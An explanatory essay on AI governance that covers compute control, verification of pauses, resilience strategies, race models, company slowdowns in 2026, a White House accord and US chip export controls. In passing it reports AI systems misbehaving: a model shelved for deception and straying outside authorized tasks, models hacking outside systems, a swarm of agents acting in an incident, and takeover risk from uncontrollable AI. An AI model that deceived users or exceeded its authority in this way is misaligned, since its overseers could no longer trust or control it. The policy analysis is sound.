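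This argument is strongest for dangers that need only a few copies of a model, such as help with making a pathogen. Running enough copies to transform AI research would take far more chips, and large clusters would be easier to find. Barnett allows a similar exception for models that become dangerous only after very long computation. So inspectors who monitored inference might still restrain some uses of a finished model.

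### What to build first

Barnett recommends five kinds of preparation, none of which would halt AI development:

1. **Track existing hardware.** Governments would look for stockpiles at home and abroad, require new chips to report their location at all times, and steer small buyers towards renting chips in the cloud.
2. **Keep the supply chain concentrated.** At a minimum, chipmaking equipment would go only to places likely to accept inspections later.
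3. **Develop ways to monitor chips.** The equipment would have to distinguish training from inference and withstand attacks by a state.
4. **Track AI capabilities.** Companies would report capabilities, incidents and hardware, with protection for whistleblowers. Inspectors might also work permanently inside companies, as they do at American nuclear plants.
5. **Engage in diplomacy.** The United States and China could begin by exchanging the locations of large data centers and information about their unreleased models.

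Barnett describes the present costs as relatively small. This claim is more plausible for research and reporting than for restrictions on equipment, which reduce suppliers' sales and give China more reason to build its own industry.

Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) recommend several of the same measures in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. But they also call for more data centers and electricity, and warn that slowing AI could delay new medicines and economic growth. They do not think the automation of AI research justifies a slowdown today. Under their version of pacing, officials would set risk thresholds in advance, and if AI research crossed one, chips and staff would shift towards safety work, defences or serving customers.

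They want the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, to maintain a registry of AI chips using chipmakers' information about their customers. The registry would be most complete if nearly all AI chips came from American designers, so they pair it with tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. It would help intelligence agencies look for undeclared data centers and give inspectors a starting point if governments later reached an agreement.

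Verification needs the most work. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on the technology. Fist and colleagues argue that without it, a reliable international agreement would need large-scale inspections or closed data centers, so a plan to pace AI could end up pausing it. People who dislike pauses therefore have a good reason to fund verification now.

Fist and colleagues propose a consortium of government and industry that would provide test hardware, build a pilot data center and run a contest. Teams in the contest would operate small clusters under mock agreements and win prizes for breaking the rules undetected or for proving that another team had broken them. An ideal cluster for developing prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars, far less than a frontier data center. They acknowledge that no contest would match an attack by a major intelligence service.

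They would use the official AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on automated research and to discuss which verification methods each country would accept. The two governments could also decide whether to audit each other or use a third party.

The two sets of recommendations conflict over publication. Fist and colleagues want companies to disclose more about what drives AI progress, so that outsiders can forecast it. They think the leading companies in both countries already know most of what would be disclosed. If that is wrong, disclosure would speed up the algorithmic progress that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse.

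If compute control stopped working, governments might still learn of a dangerous project through reporting rules, whistleblowers and diplomatic contacts, but they would have few ways to stop it short of force.

### Matching the plan to the political will

Barnett and Scher suggest that an Off Switch could have several levels, differing in how long a halt lasts and which activities it covers. The simplest version might operate only in the United States. Other writers also sort their plans by how much cooperation they can expect. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes a "Plan C" for a world in which one responsible company leads its competitors by 1 to 12 months. The company's leaders would slow down for several months to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, but would still accept a large risk to win. The AI Futures Project proposes domestic rules for a government willing to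 act alone, and Plan A for one that can reach a deal with China.

More ambitious plans for slowing AI development require more control over compute. A company that slows down by itself does not have to control anyone else's chips, and domestic rules mainly require auditors inside a few firms. A deal with China requires monitoring equipment that both governments trust. Work on that equipment has the least political support today, but it most needs an early start, because a government that waited for a crisis before developing the equipment might get it too late.

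### Could the brakes do harm?

The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) objects that an effective pause would require "systematic surveillance and control of ICT [information and communications technology] capabilities worldwide". The group recalls that the US government tried for decades to restrict encryption, partly to protect its own ability to spy. Export controls are a newer example of a power with unexpected reach. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models for all users for several weeks to comply with rules about foreign access.

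Barnett and Scher rate their own plan's risk of locking in a bad regime as medium and its other main risks as low. They would limit abuse through a treaty that binds all members equally. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, publishing what they do, and giving their powers an expiry date. He also notes that an aviation regulator can ground aircraft without building any, so a body could have the power to stop AI without controlling it. But he thinks this separation would be much harder to maintain internationally, where no neutral authority exists.

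The danger varies greatly between measures. A registry of large chip purchases reveals little about private life, but Carlsmith considers the surveillance needed to rule out secret research on algorithms much more frightening than compute monitoring. Fist and colleagues say new measures should avoid creating an apparatus likely to be misused, and they do not propose a ban on research. That makes their plan safer, but it also allows the ability to stop AI development to weaken as algorithms improve.

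The means to stop might also never work because rivals refuse to use them. The Internet Governance Project once promoted a neutral international body for identifying who was behind cyberattacks. It learned that everyone already knew what to do, and that the hard part was getting rival states to commit. Carlsmith partly answers this objection. Suppose a country believes that racing ahead alone carries a 50% risk of extinction, that letting its rival do so carries 60%, and that the risk falls to 10% if both hold back. It has good reason to race if the rival races, but if the rival waits, racing adds 40 percentage points of risk. Its best choice then depends on what it expects the rival to do, and verification could show it that. This helps only if both governments believe in the danger, because one that doesn't may race whatever the inspectors find.

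Preparation could also become a substitute for deciding. Companies can endorse better ways to stop AI development while they keep speeding it up, and politicians can fund research instead of setting limits. They can even use the argument from option value as an excuse, although one of its premises, Barnett's claim that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, is a reason not to wait. Scher and colleagues want governments to stop early for the same reason.

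Triggers chosen in advance would make delay harder to excuse. Fist and colleagues give examples such as an AI system that finds an efficient way to break widely used encryption, or one that helps someone make an effective biological weapon with modest equipment. In both cases the dangerous model would already exist, and by Barnett's reasoning governments would have lost their best chance to contain it. A useful trigger would have to come earlier, when the evidence would be weaker and the case for stopping easier to dispute.

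Carlsmith's estimates suggest that governments that take the danger seriously should start slowing AI development soon after they gain the means to do so, rather than wait for an obvious emergency. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would end both dangers, he calculates that another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks safety research could easily achieve that for at least the first few years, though perhaps not for decades.

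## Strategies that put compute control at the margin

The strategies described so far work only if advanced AI keeps requiring large numbers of chips. Some researchers consider this a poor basis for safety, for different reasons. Some expect dangerous capabilities to spread whatever governments do about chips. Others think compute control works but will eventually stop working, and a few fear that someone will find an algorithm so efficient that data centers would hardly matter.

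### Strengthening society's defenses

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, want governments to concentrate on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. Organizations adopt such technologies slowly, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control of important decisions. They worry less about a runaway superintelligence than about people using AI for terrorism, cyberwar or, most commonly, enriching themselves at others' expense.

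"AI as Normal Technology" rejects *nonproliferation*, which it defines as any attempt to limit who can obtain powerful AI, including export controls on chips. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and training keeps getting cheaper, so restrictions would have to become harsher every few years to have the same effect. A country that relied on keeping AI scarce may also have few other defenses if a thief leaks a model or an adversary trains its own.

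Resilience measures act later, after a dangerous capability exists but before it leads to disaster. Someone who wants to use AI to make a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to attempt such an attack to find gaps. These measures also work against terrorists who don't use AI.

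Suppose three such barriers each stop half of the attackers who reach them, so that one in eight gets through. If AI led eight times as many people to try, the number of successes would be the same as it was without AI or the barriers, and a single engineered pandemic could be catastrophic. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why resilience is more convincing for frequent, limited harms than for rare, enormous ones.

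Narayanan and Kapoor's best precedent is computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet, governments did not restrict access to computers. Software companies improved their operating systems, fixed flaws faster and paid people to report them. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan add that for years automated tools have been better than people at finding software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, and they came to be used mainly for defense. The two authors acknowledge that the transition was painful, with 15-year-olds taking down major websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended.

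Most of the policies in "AI as Normal Technology" would fit alongside any of the other strategies. These include early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. The exception is the paper's support for open models and more competition, which it says would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. The paper recommends pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course, but changing course on open models may be impossible because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

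Narayanan and Kapoor give chips a small role in their strategy, which would lose very little if compute control stopped working altogether. The later essay calls export controls on chips a modest measure about which reasonable people can disagree, but says that the best models are at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones. That gap is small partly because some companies sell access to their best models and others publish theirs, so it is weak evidence against compute control itself. But to widen it, governments would probably have to restrict open models and even paid access, the kind of escalation that Narayanan and Kapoor fear.

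People who rely more on compute governance can reply that some capabilities favor the attacker however well society prepares. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find cures for toxic agents that someone designed with a weaker one. For such capabilities, preventing attackers from getting the model may be worth much more than preparing for their use of it.

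A second reply concerns AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a badly behaved system to fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusts it with important ones. But developers use new models for their own research before releasing them, so slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection against an accident inside the company. The swarm of agents in the OpenAI incident acted before society had adopted it, although it did little damage.

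Resilience also depends on governments doing ordinary things well, such as passing laws, funding hospitals' computer security and getting agencies to cooperate. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at this and has done little so far. They would rather fix normal policymaking than bypass it. That is a reasonable long-term aim, but someone who expects very dangerous AI within a few years could fairly doubt that it will be achieved in time.

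### Buying time to prepare

Lennart Heim helped write the main early case for compute governance, but he has never presented it as a permanent solution. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he said he no longer saw it as sufficient on its own. A regulator can use it to see who has chips, distribute them or cut someone off, but others still have to decide what the rules should be. Heim expected compute governance to gain some years, after which defenders would need better AI than attackers have.

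Pilz and colleagues explain why the time is limited. Spending *i* on training buys *f*ₕ(*i*) computing operations, and algorithms turn those operations into performance:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Chips get cheaper and algorithms get better over time, which has two effects. Pilz and colleagues adapted these from earlier work on training data, *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). Under the *access effect*, a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. Training one standard image classifier cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Under the *performance effect*, the same spending buys a better model each year, which benefits the biggest spenders too.

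A dangerous capability will therefore usually appear first at a company with a very large budget. Smaller companies can reproduce it later, and eventually individuals can. By then the large company should have something better, which it could use for defense.

Safety depends on what people do in the interval between the leading company developing a dangerous capability and others catching up. The company has to test its model well enough to notice the danger, then tell the government. The two can use the model to find and fix weaknesses before weaker models can exploit them, while the government tightens control of other things an attacker would need, such as laboratory equipment. Some interval would exist even without compute control, because the largest spenders reach the capability first. Compute control can lengthen the interval by keeping large clusters away from reckless developers,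 and can help a government notice when it has begun.

Stricter rules can extend the interval, but regulators have to watch smaller clusters and many more owners. If compute control failed completely, the extra time would disappear, but any defenses already built would remain. That makes this strategy much less fragile than a halt, if people start building the defenses early.

The interval can also end suddenly if a company publishes its model or a spy steals it. The leader's advantage shrinks when better performance stops being useful, because followers then catch up. Large companies could still run many more copies of their models than an attacker, which would help defend computer systems but perhaps not protect against a pathogen.

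This approach is hard to combine with slowing AI development. Pilz and colleagues note that leading developers' advantage over others could narrow if they put safety ahead of new capabilities, and that a long pause would let more and more groups reach the dangerous level of capability. A government that plans to defend itself with superior AI needs its own developers to keep advancing, whereas Amodei and MIRI want them to slow down or stop. The two aims are compatible only if restrictions also hold back everyone else.

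A harder problem arises if the leader's own model is the danger. Pilz and colleagues recognize that an AI system nobody can control is a poor choice for defense. They suggest that governments prepare ways to stop particular capabilities from being developed or spreading at all, including bans on some research. MIRI's supporters can argue that there may be no defense against such a system to build in the interval, and that the interval has to last until researchers solve alignment.

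Even successful defense might be unpleasant. Wiblin imagined "sentinel AIs" that would watch the internet and act against hostile systems faster than people could follow. He thought giving machines that authority would be extremely dangerous, but could see no obvious alternative. Heim was less sure of this future. He noted that most people do not want to cause mass harm, and suggested giving data centers a large off switch in case an AI system spread through them like a computer worm. The surveillance needed for long-term compute control, however unwelcome, should be compared with this kind of permanent machine policing rather than with the present.

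### When the danger is an algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI modeled on the brain, thinks new developments would make both defensive plans obsolete. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he argues that today's language models lack a fairly simple learning method that would produce far more capable AI. His evidence that such a method exists is the human brain, whose basic design fits in a small genome. People invented farming, computers and rockets with essentially that same design.

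Byrnes guesses that about one gaming graphics chip could be enough to train and run human-level AI of this kind. Tens of thousands of people and groups around the world could then build superintelligence. He thinks governments would be only slightly better off if they knew where every giant data center was and what it was running.

He also expects very little warning. He thinks that once the new method did anything impressive, researchers might need between zero and 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence, and at most about two calendar years. Heim hopes society will build defenses with the help of slightly weaker systems, but on this timeline there would be no time to do so.

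The theory of change is therefore to solve the safety problem before anyone finds the algorithm. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to have an explicit *reward function*, the part of the system that determines which results it learns to seek. In people, something similar seems to produce compassion and the wish to follow social norms. He spent years studying how those drives might work in the brain, and in 2025 he began applying that knowledge directly to AI. If he succeeds, someone still has to persuade every capable group to use the safe design, and controlling chips would not help much with that.

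Byrnes considers restrictions on small-scale AI research too unlikely to be worth discussing, but one critic in the online discussion of Plan A wants governments to treat research on advanced learning algorithms roughly as they treat nuclear weapons research. Only people with security clearances could learn about the work, passing it on would be a serious crime, and American and Chinese officials would sit in each other's laboratories.

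This is almost the opposite of Plan A, which would have companies publish their research methods. The critic worries that one of those publications will contain the algorithm that makes chip limits useless. Plan A accepts that any secret project would have a new method as soon as it was published. It would try to reduce the risk by steering companies towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as ones that depend on particular hardware. American and Chinese regulators would also ban the most dangerous lines of research, and the evidence for each ban would be public. Outsiders could then check the regulators' work, but good evidence that a method is dangerous may also show readers how to make it work.

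Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of Plan A, replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI, and that restricting speech is generally bad. He was still open to stricter rules if governments became willing to adopt them and could limit the harm. Another participant raised a more basic problem, that if the United States and China both knew an algorithm that needed few chips, each could run it secretly and neither could verify that the other wasn't doing so. The critic agreed that this would probably still end in disaster and valued secrecy mainly for the delay.

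Supporters of compute governance can answer that a simple idea may be very hard to find. Byrnes himself gives a range of 5 to 25 years for human-level AI, and his estimate that one graphics chip would suffice rests on disputed views about what the brain computes. A shortage of chips would also slow any part of the search that needs large experiments. Byrnes concedes that he could be wrong about language models, in which case data centers would matter a great deal.

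Byrnes also expects language models to help with the search only as ordinary research tools do. If they can do much of the searching themselves, they might find his algorithm sooner than human researchers would. But running enough copies for that would probably take large data centers, where a government could limit this work.

The number of chips would also affect what happened after a discovery. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that the chips accumulated under Plan A could make runaway AI self-improvement 25 times faster if the plan collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040. A commenter objected that some steps, such as a week-long experiment, take a fixed time. Even so, a world with fewer chips could run fewer copies of a dangerous new system. But if Byrnes is right about the hardware, governments would also have to limit ordinary gaming chips,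 which even MIRI's treaty would leave in people's homes.

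## Whether a lead would be spent on safety

If Byrnes is right that one graphics chip is enough, a lead in compute is worth little. But if compute continues to determine who is ahead, a lead lowers the risk only when its holder slows down. The holder could instead use it to earn more money, build better weapons or get further ahead.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the classic model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so more safety slows a team down. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

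Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by going below *s* − Δ, so it can expect at most *s* − Δ from winning. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when

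*s* = Δ/*e*

The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, because any more caution would give the second team a reason to undercut it. If the lead is larger than the enmity, the leader can be completely safe. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity cuts that chance to 40%.

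More competitors usually make things worse, and so does more information. With µ = 2 and an enmity of 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams shrink the leader's average margin over the runner-up, from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. Information increases the danger because a team that discovers it is in a close race has much more to gain from cutting corners than a team that knows nothing about its position would gain on average. But if skill matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capabilities, adding teams can reduce the danger, because a weak team that gambles is less likely to win.

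The result about information complicates the case for outside evaluators and public reports on AI capabilities, since these also reveal how close the race is. But rivals would struggle to agree to slow down without knowing what the others are doing, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes trust harder to build. Openness is probably most dangerous when companies learn that they are evenly matched and nothing stops them from speeding up.

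The model's assumptions about the leader are optimistic. A team in the model gets nothing from winning by a wide margin, so at an enmity of 1 it spends its whole lead on safety. Real companies earn revenue from being ahead, and governments value the military advantage. A real leader may also think the risk is small. The model is therefore better evidence that a leader could be cautious without losing the race than that it would choose to be.

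### When safer technology leads to bolder use

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, models two states that learn about a technology over time. At each stage a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. Deploying the powerful version improves a state's chances of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two states alike.

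Safety research can backfire in this model. In one example with low enmity, if the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster at each attempt, neither state deploys anything while one of them is ahead. If the chance is below about 17%, both always deploy the most powerful version. Research that lowered the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore raise the overall risk, though further improvements would eventually reduce it again. At high enmity, states are more likely to be using the dangerous version already, in which case making it safer reduces the overall risk.

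Similarly, the risk from AI could rise even if a slowdown were spent on safety. If researchers found a partly effective alignment method, companies might take it as permission to hand more of their research to AI systems.

Stafford and colleagues also find that a bigger lead is not always safer. When enmity is high and the trailing state is still fairly capable, it may gamble on a technology it does not understand, because it has little hope of winning otherwise. The leader may then take more risks too, to finish first. The danger falls if the trailing state catches up, and it is often lowest if that state is so far behind that gambling is pointless. China could be in the dangerous middle position, since it is months behind and has a substantial stock of chips, though the model is far too simple to establish that. Stafford and colleagues caution against deliberately adjusting the gap between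 great powers and think reducing enmity may work better.

A leader could also trade away part of its advantage. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer, because each side does better by keeping it. But when technological dominance is very valuable, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is intermediate.

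### A country's lead and a company's lead

Amodei writes, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The AI Futures Project estimates the US lead over China at 4 to 8 months. These are informed estimates, not measurements, and Amodei runs one of the companies, but they agree that the national lead is longer than the gap between the leading American companies.

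The size of a lead limits how long its holder can delay the frontier. If the leading company stopped entirely, the frontier would move again once its nearest competitor caught up. Suppose that takes three months and China is nine months behind. The company could then delay the frontier by at most three months, while a law binding every American company could delay it by about nine, or somewhat longer if Chinese progress depends on copying American models. A six-week delay would use up half of the company's lead but only about a sixth of the country's.

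Even the national lead looks small compared with the slowdown Amodei hopes for. He once suggested using six months of a two-year lead to slow down. At that rate, a lead of 6 to 12 months would allow a slowdown of six weeks to three months. He now wants an extra year or two, so either the lead must grow a great deal or China must slow down too.

Anthropic said that a pause would require the leading laboratories to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he did not think the call was genuine and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted to keep going at full speed. The condition is reasonable for a company in a close race, but it also suits a company that would rather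 not slow down, and for a while the two would behave in the same way.

Amodei believes a company can also use its lead to set an example. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and says those companies then become more interested in the practice. He says this "race to the top" works best when the company setting the example is ahead, but admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz replies that a company can set an example from second place, and that Anthropic's push to be first makes its competitors race harder. If good practices spread about as well from second place, setting an example is a weak reason to seek the lead.

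### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic delayed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its *weights*, the numbers that make up the finished model. He said no incident had prompted the delay, which makes it the clearest case so far of a leading company giving up time for safety without an accident forcing it to.

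The delay to the frontier is much shorter than six weeks. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic continued its other research, so much of the work that leads to more capable models went on. The six-week delay may still have been costly for Anthropic, as Amodei claims, so a company could give up a good part of its commercial lead and delay dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

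Anthropic's new 14-day wait before it uses a frontier model for capabilities research may do more, if the company keeps to it. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the AI Futures Project's latest model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The 60-day wait that Amodei wants in law would delay it by about four months. Häggström had used the analogy of a driver who slows from 90 to 50 km/h in fog. After seeing that the wait was 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85.

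Investors do not seem to have minded. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it counts slightly against the idea that shareholders punish any sign of restraint. It also fits the critics' view that Anthropic gave up very little by adopting the measures.

OpenAI's decisions had more obvious causes. It paused its own model training after the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, its chief executive, later said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to harden its defenses. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards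 in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks.

Shelving a nearly finished model in a close race is a sacrifice, and it is good evidence that internal tests can stop a release. But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold it back. The company also kept developing models and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In both cases OpenAI reacted to a particular failure, which is different from slowing down because its lead was large enough to allow it.

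Other evidence about OpenAI is mixed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Altman said the company would postpone its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he expects public shareholders to make such decisions harder.

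Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune in early September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step. He wanted slowdowns to be predictable and verifiable across the frontier, and said companies still seemed to lack serious preventive controls. A company that delays a model for six weeks may be no safer if it spends that time on other things.

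### The White House accord and the case for winning first

Because the companies are so close together, the decision to spend the national lead falls mainly to the US government. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at a White House meeting between President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies. The one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules.

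The accord is some evidence for Amodei's race to the top, since Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators and its competitors endorsed something similar less than three weeks later. Outside evaluators would also help verify a later slowdown. But the accord is about how companies supervise their work, and Basu sums up its terms as saying that companies should press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Amodei called it only a start, while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

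Asked in Ireland on September 13 whether the industry should slow down, Trump said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that he also thought winning would help to address the risks. Two weeks later, just after Xi's visit, he said the country would not be "putting on brakes" and should not cooperate with China on AI. His reason, quoted in *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), was that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

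There is a serious argument for holding on to a lead. If the first country to build superintelligence can set the terms for everyone else, losing the race could be irreversible, and a safety-minded country that came second would have no say in how the winner used its AI. Someone who thinks alignment is likely to go well, or that a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as an AI disaster, should be very reluctant to give up any lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, this is a race with high enmity.

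Under the argument for racing, slowing down is never acceptable, because a country that is behind cannot risk it and a country that is ahead must protect its position. Aschenbrenner and Amodei want a lead so that it can be used for safety, whereas Trump wants to keep it. Winning the race also does not solve the alignment problem, because a misaligned system is dangerous even to the country that builds it first.

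Trump's statements are good evidence about current policy but weaker evidence about what an American government would do after a serious accident or under another president. He accepted some need for regulation, and he had agreed to the incident line with Xi days before he ruled out cooperation. Public opinion may also favor a slowdown. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, 55% of respondents said it would be good to slow AI development. But House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium, saying the country would "lose the race to China", and bipartisan talks on a Senate bill had stalled. For now, Washington would probably not impose a slowdown even if the American lead grew.

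### Evidence that would settle it

A promise that a company would lose a lot by breaking would be much better evidence that it would spend a lead on safety than essays or voluntary delays. The leader will have the most to gain from continuing just when continuing becomes dangerous, so the commitment has to be binding before then. A federal law that required a waiting period and penalized violations would make it binding. The White House is considering giving its accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but compulsory audits would not slow any company down unless the law also set consequences for failing one.

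A useful trigger for slowing down would specify both a condition and a response. For example, Congress could require every frontier company to stop using its newest models for AI research once AI systems can do most of that research without human help, and to wait for evaluators' approval before resuming. It could also specify how large the lead over China must be for the rule to apply. Trump describes the lead as large and Amodei puts it at 6 to 12 months at most, but neither has said how large a lead would oblige the country to slow down, or by how much. It would be hard to measure the lead against a fixed threshold and easy to dispute the result, but people could see if anyone kept raising the threshold.

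The most direct evidence would be how companies use their chips. During Anthropic's six-week delay, the chips meant for pretraining could run alignment experiments, serve paying customers or test ideas for a more capable model. Only the alignment experiments would clearly count as spending the lead on safety. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, notes that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety work. This is encouraging but hard to judge without figures. The evaluators now embedded at Anthropic could report the share of staff and compute in each kind of work before, during and after the delay. The same figures, collected from every company every year, would test the strategy itself. If export controls widened the American lead, but the share of compute for safety stayed flat and frontier training continued at full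 speed, the extra lead would not have been spent on safety.

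## Whether chip export controls raise or lower catastrophic risk

Export controls on chips are the main way the United States tries to widen its lead over China. They also affect risk regardless of how the United States uses that lead, because they influence how many companies can build frontier models, what those companies publish and whether Beijing will negotiate. There is a good deal of evidence about how the controls affect China's AI industry but very little about how they affect the chance of a catastrophe, so much of the debate about catastrophic risk rests on argument.

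### American controls from 2022 to 2026

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) traces the first three years of the chip controls. The rules of October 7, 2022 covered advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded by offering Chinese customers the A800 and H800, chips that exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted those chips too, and Nvidia designed the weaker H20. In December 2024 the bureau extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work at full speed.

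In its last days, on January 15, 2025, the Biden administration issued the *AI Diffusion Rule*, which would have extended chip export licensing worldwide. The United States and 18 partners were exempt, most other countries faced limits on computing power imports, and China, Russia and North Korea could expect to be refused licenses. On May 13, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security told enforcement officials to ignore the rule (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025).

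The Trump administration both tightened and loosened the controls on China. It required a license for the H20 in the spring of 2025, then approved sales in August in return for 15% of the proceeds. On December 8 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, 2026, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about the H200's performance. Sellers had to certify that China would get at most half as many of a given chip as American customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment. The chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

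Few chips shipped at first. House records show that the bureau approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December and May, but the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told Congress in July that deliveries had been "trivial". Deliveries grew later in the year, and *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports sales of $2.4 billion in the latest quarter, or roughly 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. Nvidia ended the sales in November, days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down. Huang had brokered the arrangement with Trump, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

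The newest rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Chinese companies had been getting around the ban on buying restricted chips by renting them in other countries. Sellers now need a license to supply chips to any data center worldwide that provides "significant" computing to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is about 750 H100s. Data centers that already serve such customers have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except to qualifying American-owned buyers, and it formally repeals most of the diffusion rule. Applications to sell chips above the H200's level to China still face a presumption of denial.

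### How much the controls slow Chinese AI

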